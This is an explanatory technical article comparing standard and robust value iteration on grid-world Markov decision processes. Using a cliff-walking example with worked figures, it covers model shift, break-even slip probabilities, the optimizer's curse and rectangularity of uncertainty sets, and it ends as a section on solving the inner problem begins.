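# Robust and standard value iteration in grid worlds: why a plan made for one model can run beside a catastrophe

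## Grid worlds, Markov decision processes and value iteration

Value iteration is a method for computing the best way to act when actions have uncertain results. Standard value iteration uses a single model of the world and finds the plan with the best expected outcome if that model is right. Robust value iteration uses a set of models and finds the plan that does best under the worst of them. The difference shows up in a grid world, a simple map of square cells on which an agent, such as a robot, moves one cell at a time. In one example, a cliff runs along the bottom edge, with the start at one end of the cliff and the goal at the other. If every move succeeds in a standard planner's model, the planner sends the agent along the row beside the cliff, because no route is shorter. A robust planner that allows for moves going astray will often send the agent one row further away, which takes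 two extra moves. Those moves are unnecessary if moves never go astray, but if they do, the agent beside the cliff may fall and never reach the goal.

### States, actions and costs

Both planners treat the grid as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model for making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, here the cell it occupies. An *action* is a choice available in that state, here a move up, down, left or right. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in cell $s$ puts the agent in cell $s'$. If a move to the right works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, the cell to the right has probability 0.9 and the current cell has probability 0.1. The *slip probability* is the chance that a move ends in a cell other than the intended one, which is 0.1 in this example.

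"Markov" refers to a restriction: the chances depend on the current cell and action, and not on how the agent got there. (If the floor grew more slippery with each visit, the cell alone would no longer do as a state. The state would have to include the number of visits.)

Each move has a *cost* $c(s, a, s')$, which may depend on where the agent lands. Much of the literature maximises rewards instead, but as Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a change of sign turns one convention into the other without changing the results. Costs suit a grid better because the cost of a safe route is its number of moves.

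A *policy* assigns an action to every cell, so unlike a route, it also covers cells the agent reaches only after a slip. The *value* of a cell under a policy is the expected total cost from that cell onwards. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later costs, so a cost $k$ moves away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its size. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a loss of 100 that lies ten moves ahead counts as about 35, so discounting gives distant hazards less weight. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues after each move. Tasks with a natural end, such as the cliff grid below, can do without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), and the cliff grid does so.

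### Value iteration, sweep by sweep

Write $V^*(s)$ for the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from cell $s$. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,c(s, a, s') + \gamma V^*(s')\,\bigr]$$

In words, the value of a cell is the expected cost of the best next move plus the discounted value of wherever that move lands. Cells that end the run have value 0. There is one such equation for every other cell, with unknown values on both sides, and the minimum stops ordinary linear algebra from solving them directly. Value iteration gets round this by using the equation as an update rule:

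1. Give every cell a first guess, say 0. Cells that end the run keep the value 0 throughout.
2. For each cell and each action, take the average over possible next cells of the cost of getting there plus $\gamma$ times that cell's old value, with the transition probabilities as weights.
3. Make the smallest of these averages the cell's new value. One pass through all the cells is a *sweep*.
4. Repeat until a sweep changes no value by more than a small threshold.
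5. In each cell, choose the action that gives the minimum. These choices are the policy.

(Robust value iteration alters step 2, where it uses the worst average over a set of models.)

A strip of four cells, A, B, C and a goal on the right, is enough to show this. The agent can move left or right, each move costs 1, there is no discounting, and a move into the wall leaves the agent in place. In the left half of the table, every move succeeds. In the right half, one move in five fails and the agent stays where it is.

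| Sweep | A, no slips | B, no slips | C, no slips | A, slip 0.2 | B, slip 0.2 | C, slip 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.36 | 1.24 |
| Limit | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Without slips, the first sweep gives C its correct value, the second B and the third A. Correct values spread from the goal one cell per sweep, and a fourth sweep changes nothing. *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2017) accordingly treats value iteration as an extension of Bellman–Ford, a textbook algorithm for finding shortest routes when every move has a certain outcome.

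With slips, the values approach their limits gradually. C's third value, for instance, is 0.8 × (1 + 0) + 0.2 × (1 + 1.2) = 1.24. Its error is 0.25 after the first sweep, 0.05 after the second and 0.01 after the third. The error shrinks fivefold each time because only a fifth of the old value feeds into the new one.

### Why the sweeps converge

Value iteration converges to $V^*$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. If two tables of values differ by at most $d$ in every cell, then in a sweep of each, the averages over next cells also differ by at most $d$, and discounting reduces that bound to $\gamma d$. Taking the minimum over actions cannot increase it. A sweep leaves $V^*$ unchanged, so if one of the tables is $V^*$, each sweep multiplies the other table's largest error by at most $\gamma$. After $t$ sweeps, that error is at most $\gamma^t$ times its initial value. At $\gamma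 = 0.9$, 22 sweeps cut it to less than a tenth.

Grand-Clément also gives a stopping test. If a sweep would change no cell by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, every cell's value is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, and the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. For example, at $\gamma = 0.9$, if the values are off by up to 0.01, the policy can fall short by up to 0.18.

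This argument fails at $\gamma = 1$, because multiplying by 1 shrinks nothing. The undiscounted case still works because runs end. Such tasks are called stochastic shortest path problems, and *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) builds on *proper* policies, which reach an end state with probability 1 from every starting state. Suppose the grid has at least one proper policy and the sweeps start from 0. After $n$ sweeps, each cell holds the lowest expected cost of the next $n$ moves. This value never falls as $n$ grows, since no move has a negative cost, and it never exceeds the finite cost of the proper policy, so it converges to a limit. The limit satisfies the Bellman equation, and the policy that step 5 takes from it costs no more than the limit, so that policy is optimal. A policy that wanders forever cannot be optimal, because each move costs 1 and the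 total is infinite.

### The cliff grid

The worked example is a variant of a standard test problem. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* is the usual software version, part of an open-source library of practice environments for learning agents. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start (S) at the bottom left, the goal (G) at the bottom right and ten cliff cells (C) between them:

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
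.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

The agent makes decisions in 37 of the 48 cells: the three upper rows and the start. Each move gives a reward of −1, and a move off the edge of the map leaves the agent where it is.

In the usual version, a step into the cliff has a cost of 100 and sends the agent back to the start, and the run continues until the agent reaches the goal. In the worked example, a fall ends the run, and the fatal move has a cost of 100 instead of 1. This keeps the arithmetic simple and makes the cliff a *hazard* in the strict sense, a cell that ends the run or carries a very large cost. It also slightly lowers the total cost of a fall, since the usual version adds at least 13 moves for the second attempt. Because a fall ends the run, a penalty of 10 would make stepping off the cliff at once the lowest-cost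 plan from the start.

The *edge path* goes one cell up, eleven to the right and one down, for 13 moves, directly beside the cliff. The *detour* goes two up, eleven right and two down, for 15 moves, with an empty row between it and the cliff. If every move succeeds, value iteration gives the start a value of 13 and its policy follows the edge path. All figures for this grid are calculated from these rules, not taken from a published experiment.

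### Nominal models and model shift

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) write in their survey, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, that the core assumption behind MDPs is that the transition probabilities are known precisely, and that this often isn't possible in practice. A planner instead uses a *nominal model*, a single estimate of the probabilities that it treats as true. The policy that is optimal under that estimate is the *nominal policy*.

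The estimate often comes from counting how many times each action in each cell led to each next cell and using the frequencies as probabilities. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources for such data: a simulator that can be queried at will, live interaction with the environment, and logs of past behaviour, which may hardly cover some cells. In the approach it calls model-based, the planner then optimises as if the estimate were accurate. Some numbers are an engineer's guess, with no data behind them.

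Counting is least reliable for rare events, such as the slips that matter beside a cliff. Suppose an engineer watches 50 moves and sees no slips. The estimated slip probability is then 0. But if the true probability were 5%, 50 moves would still pass without a slip about 8% of the time (0.95 to the power of 50 is 0.077). The cliff grid has 37 cells with four actions each, so there are 148 separate distributions to estimate, unless one assumes that the floor is equally slippery everywhere.

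*Model shift* is any difference between the nominal model and the world in which the agent uses the policy. A slip is not in itself a model shift. If the model has moves failing one time in ten and they do fail one time in ten, standard value iteration has already weighed that risk, and its policy is optimal on average. The trouble starts when the probabilities themselves are off, and on a grid this can happen in several ways:

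- The slip changes. Gymnasium's cliff has an optional slippery setting, off by default. In the copy that EnvPool's *toy text* documents, each move goes in the intended direction or in one of the two perpendicular ones, with equal chance. Take a policy computed for the default version and run it there, and each step to the right along the edge has one chance in three of going over.
- A wind sets in. Moves that the model treats as equally likely to drift either way now drift mostly towards the cliff. The overall slip probability can stay exactly the same while the danger grows.
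- The hazards move. Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a grid with holes in the ice, can generate its maps at random as well as vary how often moves succeed, so a policy computed for one map may lead straight into a hole on another.

It is hard to tell in advance how much harm a small error will do. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that optimal policies may be sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities, and Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, give the same reason for planning against a set of models. This sensitivity arises because a slip probability affects where the agent is after one move, and therefore after each later move, so one wrong number can enter the calculation of a plan's cost many times.

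Expected cost includes a rare disaster as one term in a sum, weighted by its probability. On the cliff grid, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fall adds about 0.1 to the expected cost of a plan, the same as a tenth of a move. The sum treats a fall as no different in kind from a long walk. Suppose one plan always needs 20 moves, and another needs 10 moves eight times in nine but goes off the cliff on its first move the ninth time. Both have an expected cost of 20, so standard value iteration ranks them equally. One may object to this even when the model is perfect, and risk-averse planning starts from that objection.

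Model shift is a separate problem, and weighting losses by probability makes it worse, because it multiplies any error in the probability by the size of the loss. Suppose the penalty for a fall is 100. If the nominal chance of a fall is 0.001 and the real chance is 0.05, the planner calculates an expected loss of 0.1 instead of 5. If the nominal chance is exactly 0, the term disappears, and raising the penalty to a million would not change the planned route.

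## Why the best plan for one model runs beside the hazard

When a hazard lies between the start and the goal, the shortest way round it passes as close to it as the rules allow. *Shortest-Path Roadmaps*, part of a textbook on robot motion planning, explains that when a robot moves freely instead of from cell to cell, its shortest paths tend to graze the corners of obstacles. If the robot may not touch an obstacle, it has no shortest path, because it could always pass a little closer to the corner. On a grid, the robot can get no closer than the neighboring cell, so the shortest path uses the row next to the cliff. Whether that path also has the lowest expected cost depends on how often the agent falls.

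### What the edge path costs

Suppose that each move from a cell directly above the cliff has probability $p$ of taking the agent over, and that all other moves succeed. (The start is next to a cliff cell too, but both routes begin with the same move up, so a risk there wouldn't change which one is better.)

The edge path has 13 moves, and the agent makes 10 of them directly above the cliff. It survives all ten with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, so the chance of a fall is $F = 1-(1-p)^{10}$. The expected number of moves above the cliff, counting a fatal one, is $1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^9$, which equals $F/p$. Each of these costs 1, and a fatal move costs 99 more. The other three moves add 3:

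$$\text{expected cost of the edge path} = 3 + \bigl(1-(1-p)^{10}\bigr)\left(\frac{1}{p} + 99\right)$$

(The 3 includes the last move into the goal, which an agent that falls never makes. An exact count would be lower by 0.01 at $p = 0.001$ and by 0.1 at $p = 0.01$, so the simpler formula is accurate enough here.) The detour enters the row above the cliff only in the two end columns, and its cost is 15 for any $p$.

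| Slip probability beside the cliff | Chance of a fall on the edge path | Expected cost, edge path | Expected cost, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 13 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 13.94 | 15 |
| 0.002 | 2.0% | 14.87 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 22.03 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 50.75 | 15 |

The two costs are equal at the *break-even slip probability*, $p \approx 0.0021$, or about one slip in 470 moves. Standard value iteration sends the agent along the edge when $p$ is below this value and along the detour when it is above. A route that follows the edge for part of the way and then leaves it is not worth considering, because it takes at least as many moves as the detour (15) and still carries some of the risk.

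### What moves the break-even point

For small $p$, the edge path's extra cost is roughly the number of exposed moves, times $p$, times the extra cost of a fall. If there are $n$ exposed moves, the fatal move costs $L$ and the detour takes $d$ extra moves, the break-even point is therefore near

$$p^* \approx \frac{d}{n(L-1)}$$

For the cliff grid this gives 2/990, or 0.0020. The true figure is slightly higher because an agent that falls does not walk the remaining steps. The table below lists the break-even points from the full formula, with one quantity changed at a time.

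| Grid | Break-even slip probability |
|---|---|
| Cliff grid (fall costs 100, 10 exposed moves, 2 extra moves) | 0.0021 |
| Fall costs 50 | 0.0046 |
| Fall costs 1,000 | 0.0002 |
| 5 exposed moves | 0.0042 |
| 20 exposed moves | 0.0011 |
| Detour of 4 extra moves | 0.0043 |
| Detour of 10 extra moves | 0.011 |

The break-even point also depends on where the agent is. At $p = 0.003$ the best plan from the start is the detour, but an agent placed above one of the last few cliff cells does better to continue along the edge, because stepping up would add two moves and reduce its exposure very little.

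Telling such small probabilities apart takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the slip probability is below 0.0021, an engineer would have to watch about 1,400 moves beside the cliff without seeing a slip. If the penalty for a fall is 1,000, the number rises to about 15,000, because a larger penalty makes rarer slips matter, and rarer slips take longer to detect.

### Four reasons for an edge path

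A planner can end up on the edge for quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The edge path is the right choice if the slip probability really is 0.001 and 100 is a fair measure of what a fall costs. Then 1,000 runs along the edge cost about 13,940 in total, including some ten falls, and 1,000 detours cost 15,000. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) shows a similar trade-off in a grid of 3 rows and 4 columns, where the reward is +1 at the goal and −1 at a hazard cell. A move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and to either side with probability 0.1 each. With the noise and the hazard fixed, the optimal policy depends on the cost per move. When that cost is between 0.085 and 0.4278, the policy takes the shortest route to the goal and accepts some risk of hitting the hazard. When it is less than 0.0221, the policy takes no risk: beside the hazard, the agent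 pushes against a wall until a sideways slip moves it away.

A second possibility is that the slip probability is higher than the planner's estimate. If the estimate is 0.001 and the true value is 0.01, the planner chooses the edge path at an expected cost of 13.94, but the true expected cost is 22.03, which is 7 more than the detour. A planner that makes the opposite error, estimating 0.01 when the true value is 0.001, takes the detour and wastes only about one move per run, or two if the agent never slips. Overestimating the danger does less harm because the detour's cost doesn't depend on $p$, so the planner gets exactly the cost it expected.

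If a model gives a fall probability zero, no penalty for falling has any effect on the plan. A higher penalty can make up for an underestimate that is still above zero. With an estimate of 0.001, for example, raising the penalty for a fall to 1,000 puts the break-even point at 0.0002, and the planner takes the detour. With an estimate of 0, the planner doesn't favour a safe route even when it is just as short. The two routes tie, and the choice may depend on the order in which the code lists the actions. Zeros arise easily when the model is built from counts. In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) treat every transition missing from their data as impossible. They acknowledge that this introduces a further bias, which their analysis leaves out.

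Finally, even when the probabilities are right, the penalty for disaster may be too small. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give an example with four states in a chain, where the unsafe state is closer to the start than the goal is. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is 1, the same as for any other move, the optimal policy goes straight into it. When all moves succeed, a penalty above 2 is enough to make the optimal policy go to the goal. If moves towards the goal often fail, the penalty has to be larger, because otherwise the agent does better to end the run in the unsafe state than to keep trying. In Gao's grid, too, when the penalty for each move exceeds 1.6284, an agent near the −1 cell heads into it on purpose, because that is the quickest way to end the run.

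Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive a penalty large enough to make the optimal policy minimise the chance of an unsafe ending. An environment with a larger *diameter* or lower *controllability* calls for a larger penalty. Diameter is the largest expected number of moves before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end the run. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. Both depend on the transition probabilities, so a planner that computes the penalty from a wrong model can get the penalty wrong.

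Discounting can also lead a planner to accept a risk of disaster that it would otherwise avoid. Suppose each move carries a penalty of 1, and a precaution takes two extra moves now but removes a 10% chance of losing 100 thirty moves later. Without discounting, the precaution adds a penalty of 2 and prevents an expected loss of 10, so the planner takes it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty is 1.9 but the expected loss is only 0.42, so the planner skips the precaution.

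Discounting can also push the path away from the hazard, as it does in the cliff grid. At $p = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted penalty is 7.96 for the edge path and 7.94 for the detour, so the planner takes the detour. Without discounting, it would take the edge path. The detour's two extra moves lengthen the run at its end, where discounting reduces their combined penalty to 0.48. A fall comes earlier, so its penalty is discounted less.

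The effect reverses again if the agent gets its reward on arrival and no penalty for moving. Model AI Assignments' *Project 3*, a set of programming exercises for students, includes such a grid, with a nearby exit worth 1, a distant exit worth 10 and a row of cliff cells worth −10. At $\gamma = 0.9$, two extra moves on the way to the distant exit reduce its value from 10 to 8.1. At $\gamma = 0.5$, they reduce it to 2.5, which makes a risky shortcut much more attractive. Students have to find values of the discount factor, the noise and the reward per move that make the same algorithm risk the cliff or avoid it.

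### Why optimisation seeks out underestimated danger

An estimate from data is about equally likely to be too high or too low. The errors still don't cancel out over many cells, because the planner uses the estimates to choose its route.

Suppose the map has ten separate ledges, each with the same length and exposure as the edge path, and the true slip probability on all of them is 0.05. An engineer tests each ledge with 50 moves. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that they equal 0.05 on average. Even one slip in 50 moves gives an estimate of 0.02, well above break-even, so the planner uses a ledge only if its test showed no slips. Any single ledge has an 8% chance of showing none, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 55%. When that happens, the planner picks a ledge that looks perfectly safe and calculates an expected cost of 13, while the true expected cost is 50.75.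 Adding nine equally dangerous ledges to a map with one therefore raises the chance of this mistake from 8% to 55%.

Smith and Winkler (2006) describe the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If a decision-maker picks the option with the best estimate, the outcome is on average worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. Mannor and colleagues explain how this arises in a Markov decision process. Their smallest example has one state and two actions, both with random rewards that average zero. The planner estimates each average from $n$ samples and takes the action with the higher estimate. The higher of two noisy estimates is positive on average, so the planner predicts a gain where none exists. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted gain is about $0.56/\sqrt{n}$ on average.

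The error also spreads to neighbouring cells. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example in which the agent can either stop with a reward of 0 or go on to a state with many actions, whose rewards each average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better, but among many noisy estimates, one will probably be above 0 by chance, which makes the state appear worth entering. The overview discusses this as a problem for agents that learn by trial and error, but it also happens when value iteration runs on an estimated model, because each sweep passes the highest estimated value back to the neighbouring cells.

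Mannor and colleagues also measured the effect, using records from a mail-order firm with 1.72 million customers. In their model, a customer's purchase history determines one of 64 states, and the firm decides whether to send a catalogue. They first estimated the value of the firm's existing policy from each of 250 separate samples of about 657,000 observations. The estimates averaged $28.65 per customer, against $28.54 from the full data, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits their analysis of fixed policies, where the bias shrinks faster than the random scatter as data accumulate.

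They then used an algorithm to find the best policy from about 1.6 million observations, which was 1% of the data, and evaluated that policy on the rest. The estimate from the data used to choose the policy was too high by about 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59. This bias was far larger than that of the earlier estimate, even though that one used less data, because here the same data had also selected the policy. When they used 20% of the data, the bias fell to between 0.4% and 1.8%, depending on the discount factor, and the policy fell short of the best one by up to 1%. No single catalogue mailing can ruin the firm the way a fall from a cliff can ruin a robot, so we can infer little about a robot from these percentages. The direction of the error does carry over, since it follows from taking a maximum (or, with costs, a minimum).

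Their remedy is to evaluate the chosen policy on fresh data. On the ledges this would work quite well as a warning, because 50 new moves on the chosen ledge would include at least one slip 92% of the time. The evaluation corrects the estimate of how well the plan will perform but doesn't supply a better plan. Mannor and colleagues write that they have no solution for finding one, and that a general solution seems unlikely because the data lack the necessary information.

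### Near-ties

Value iteration picks the action with the lowest expected cost, however small the margin. At $p = 0.002$, the edge path has an expected cost of 14.87 and the detour 15, a difference of less than 1%. But the edge path's cost rises by about 0.9 for every 0.001 increase in slip probability, while the detour's stays the same. The planner's output doesn't show this difference, because the table of values gives only one number for the start, 14.87, and not how that number changes with $p$.

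Li, Lan and Zhao (2022), in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, construct a case where the option that looks slightly better can lose almost all its value after a small model shift. The agent can go right for an immediate reward of 1, or left through a chain of $k$ states to a single reward worth $1+\varepsilon$ after discounting. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, left is better by 1%, so the nominal policy goes left.

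Suppose instead that each step along the chain succeeds with probability 0.99 rather than 1, and that a failure leaves the agent in a dead end permanently. Going left is worth $1.01 \times 0.99^{k-1}$, which is slightly worse than going right when $k = 2$. The value falls to 0.37 when $k = 100$ and to less than 0.01 when $k = 500$. Choosing a direction by coin toss at the start would do better than following the nominal policy. An agent that goes right gets 1 in either model, and gives up only 0.01 if the nominal model is correct.

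A fair objection is that the example is contrived, since the reward at the end of a long chain must be enormous to still matter after discounting. Li and colleagues attribute the fragility to sparse rewards, where everything depends on one reward at the end, and point out that this is common in practice. The cliff grid has no such reward, but it also has a long run of moves that must all succeed.

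### Value iteration with an honest noise model

Standard value iteration can avoid the hazard without considering a worst case. If its model has a slip probability of 0.01, the resulting plan takes the detour, because 15 is less than 22.03.

Larger examples show the same behaviour. Becker (2015), in *MDP robot grid-world example*, runs value iteration for two robots among obstacles. One always moves exactly as commanded, and the other sometimes veers off by 45 degrees. The second robot's optimal policy avoids narrow passages and steers towards the middle of corridors, without any added rule about keeping clear of walls. Alterovitz, Simeon and Goldberg (2007), in *The Stochastic Motion Roadmap*, apply the idea to medical needles that follow curved paths through soft tissue. Their planner builds uncertainty in the needle's motion into a Markov decision process, and its plans are significantly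 more likely to succeed than shortest-path plans. Much of the difference between "standard" and "robust" paths in simple demonstrations arises because only the robust planner's model includes noise, so a fair test of robust planning has to give the standard planner the best noise model available.

Even then, the margin may be thin. In Gao's grid with a penalty of 0.04 per move, the third cell of the top row is three moves from the goal by a route that passes beside the −1 cell, and seven moves by the route around the other side of the wall. The optimal policy takes the long route, which is worth 0.651, compared with 0.632 for starting on the short one. If the model had no noise, the short route would be better. The safe choice therefore depends on the noise estimate, and if that estimate is low enough, the policy will take the short route instead.

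The mistake is therefore to treat a single estimate as certain. A little doubt can change the best plan. Suppose an engineer's best guess for the cliff grid is $p = 0.001$, but the true value might be 0.01. If the chance of the higher value is more than about 13%, the detour has the lower expected cost. A standard planner would choose the detour if the engineer replaced the best guess with the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities, but the engineer would need to know those probabilities. A robust planner doesn't need them, because it compares the routes at the worse value, $p = 0.01$.

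## How robust value iteration works

Robust value iteration finds the policy with the best worst-case result by sweeping through the grid, much like standard value iteration. Listing every policy and finding the worst model for each would identify the same policy, but the cliff grid alone has about 10²² policies, far too many to check.

### A game between the planner and nature

The *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of transition models that the planner guards against. Write $C(\pi, P)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $P$. The robust planner solves

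$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; C(\pi, P)$$

Researchers treat this as a two-player game. The planner chooses a policy, then an imaginary opponent, usually called nature or the adversary, chooses the model in the set that gives this policy the highest cost. (With rewards instead of costs, the planner maximises and nature minimises, so the problem is usually called "max-min".) The opponent is only a device for finding the worst model, and the set limits how bad that model can be. If the set contains only the nominal model, the game reduces to the standard problem.

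In the cliff grid, suppose the nominal slip probability beside the cliff is 0.001, but the true value could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.01. Against the edge path, nature chooses 0.01, which raises the expected cost to 21.93, so the robust planner takes the detour at 15. (The earlier figure of 22.03 for the edge path came from a formula that counts the last move even after a fall. The figures in this section leave that move out.)

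### The robust update

The standard update for a cell is

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,c(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\,\bigr]$$

and the robust update is

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_a \; \boxed{\max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[\,c(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\,\bigr]$$

The standard and robust updates differ only in the boxed maximum. $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains every next-cell distribution that the uncertainty set allows for action $a$ in cell $s$. The standard update always uses the same distribution, while the robust update uses the worst one for the current table of values. Finding that distribution is the *inner problem*.

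From the cell above the last cliff cell, a safe move to the right costs 1 and leaves one more move to the goal, for a total of 2. A fall costs 100. At the nominal slip probability of 0.001, the expected cost is 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 100 = 2.098. The robust update takes the highest expected cost over all slip probabilities from 0 to 0.01. The expected cost rises with the slip probability, so the worst case is 0.01, which gives 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98.

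That increase doesn't change the best action in this cell, since stepping up and going round would cost 4.96. The added cost accumulates further back. The table gives the values for cells in the row above the cliff, assuming the agent follows the best policy after the move shown.

| Cliff cells still to pass | Nominal value | Robust, move right | Robust, step up | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
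| 1 | 2.10 | 2.98 | 4.96 | right |
| 2 | 3.19 | 4.94 | 5.95 | right |
| 3 | 4.29 | 6.88 | 6.94 | right |
| 4 | 5.39 | 8.80 | 7.93 | up |
| 5 | 6.48 | 9.84 | 8.92 | up |
| 10 | 11.93 | 14.74 | 13.87 | up |

The nominal policy moves right in all of these cells. The robust policy moves right only when three or fewer cliff cells remain, and otherwise steps away from the edge. In the corner cell directly above the start, the robust cost is 14.87 for moving right and 14 for moving up. An agent that starts at S therefore never enters the dangerous part of the row, and the robust value of the start is 15.

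### Rectangularity

The update finds the worst distribution for each cell and action separately. This is valid only if all these distributions can occur together in a single permitted model. The assumption that they can is called *rectangularity*, after the rectangle, in which any permitted $x$ can go with any permitted $y$.

The assumption has two common versions. In an *sa-rectangular* set, nature can choose separately for each pair of state and action. In an *s-rectangular* set, it can choose separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on one another. The update above is for sa-rectangular sets.

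To see why the update is valid for sa-rectangular sets, suppose the sweeps have converged, and collect the worst distribution for every cell and action. Together, these distributions form one model in the set. The robust values satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation for this model, so no policy can achieve a lower cost under it. The robust policy costs no more than these values under any other model in the set, because every other choice of distributions gives an equal or lower average. Neither the planner nor nature can therefore improve on this outcome. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) call this perfect duality in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and point out that it makes no difference which of the two moves first.

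A steady wind is an example of uncertainty that isn't rectangular. Suppose a corridor has a cliff on its south side for five cells and then on its north side for the next five. The wind blows either north or south for the whole run, and each move with a cliff on the downwind side has a 1% chance of ending in a fall. Whichever way the wind blows, only half the corridor is dangerous, so the chance of a fall is 4.9%. The robust update, however, assumes that the wind blows south in the first half and north in the second, which raises the calculated chance to 9.6%.

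In such cases the sweeps solve the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. The larger set includes every original model, so the computed value is a valid upper limit on the cost, but may be too pessimistic. The set for the cliff grid isn't rectangular either, because all cells share a single unknown slip probability. But 0.01 is the worst value in every cell, so letting the probability differ between cells doesn't raise the worst-case cost.

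Grand-Clément also shows that the assumption is hard to weaken. When the planner can randomise, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set of models, with all their mixtures added, is s-rectangular.

Convergence, by contrast, doesn't depend on rectangularity. A standard sweep multiplies the largest gap between two tables of values by at most $\gamma$, and taking the highest average over a set of distributions cannot widen that gap. The robust update is therefore a contraction too, and the same error bounds and stopping test apply. If the set isn't rectangular, the sweeps still converge just as quickly but may converge to the wrong values.

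This argument doesn't cover the cliff grid, which has no discounting. Every slip there ends the run, and no sensible plan lasts longer than 15 moves, so 15 sweeps are enough. Other undiscounted grids need more care, because nature can keep the agent from ever finishing if the set allows a move to fail every time.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of one given policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. In the proof, the nodes are states, and nature alone decides where the agent goes along the network's links. The agent earns a reward whenever it is at its home node, so nature tries to keep it away for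 as long as possible. The probabilities of moving into each node must also add up to 1, which makes nature's choices at different nodes depend on each other.

Under this constraint, the average time between visits home cannot exceed the number of nodes, $n$. Nature can push the discounted reward down to its theoretical minimum, $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, only if every trip takes exactly $n$ moves, which requires a round trip through all the nodes. A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether such a trip exists. The problem is hard because the constraint ties the nodes together, and rectangularity rules out such constraints.

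### A worst case that is fixed and one that changes

Nature might choose a model once, before the run, or choose again at every move. A floor whose slipperiness is unknown but constant fits the first description, and a gusty wind fits the second. Nature has more freedom when it can change the model, so the worst case is at least as bad. Nilim and El Ghaoui note that a set of models is much easier to estimate from data if the probabilities are constant, but their recursion solves the game in which the probabilities change. They therefore estimate the set as if the probabilities were constant, and use the solution of the changing game as an upper limit on the cost.

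*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proves that, for sa-rectangular sets, the two games have the same value if the agent always acts the same way in the same cell. Against such a policy, nature faces an ordinary discounted Markov decision process whose actions are the distributions it may choose. Such a process always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice on every visit to a state, so nature gains nothing by varying its choice.

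An agent with memory could learn about a fixed model during the run and adapt. Iyengar writes that a planner facing a fixed model should also consider policies with memory. But Grand-Clément's results imply that memory cannot improve the worst case for sa-rectangular sets with discounting. Each such set contains a model under which the robust policy is already optimal, so an agent that learned this model was the true one could do no better. Memory can still help when the true model is milder.

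A small example from Grand-Clément shows how much these distinctions can matter. An agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the agent then returns to the doors. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best guaranteed return depends on what nature may do:

| What nature may do | Best guaranteed return | How the agent achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the good door for the whole run | 4.29 | toss a coin once, then use what it learned |
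| Rearrange the doors before each choice | 2.37 | toss a coin every time |
| Rearrange them after seeing each choice | 0 | no policy helps |

The last row corresponds to an sa-rectangular set, in which nature can make both doors bad. In the first row, memory helps because the set contains only two models, and the agent can distinguish them after a single observation. If the set also included a model in which each door gives a reward at random half the time, there would be nothing to learn, and the guaranteed return would fall to 2.37. This is why results for s-rectangular sets usually require the set to be convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its models.

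### Solving the inner problem

Robust value iteration solves the inner problem for every cell and action in every sweep, so each solution has to be quick. The method for solving it depends on the shape of the uncertainty set.

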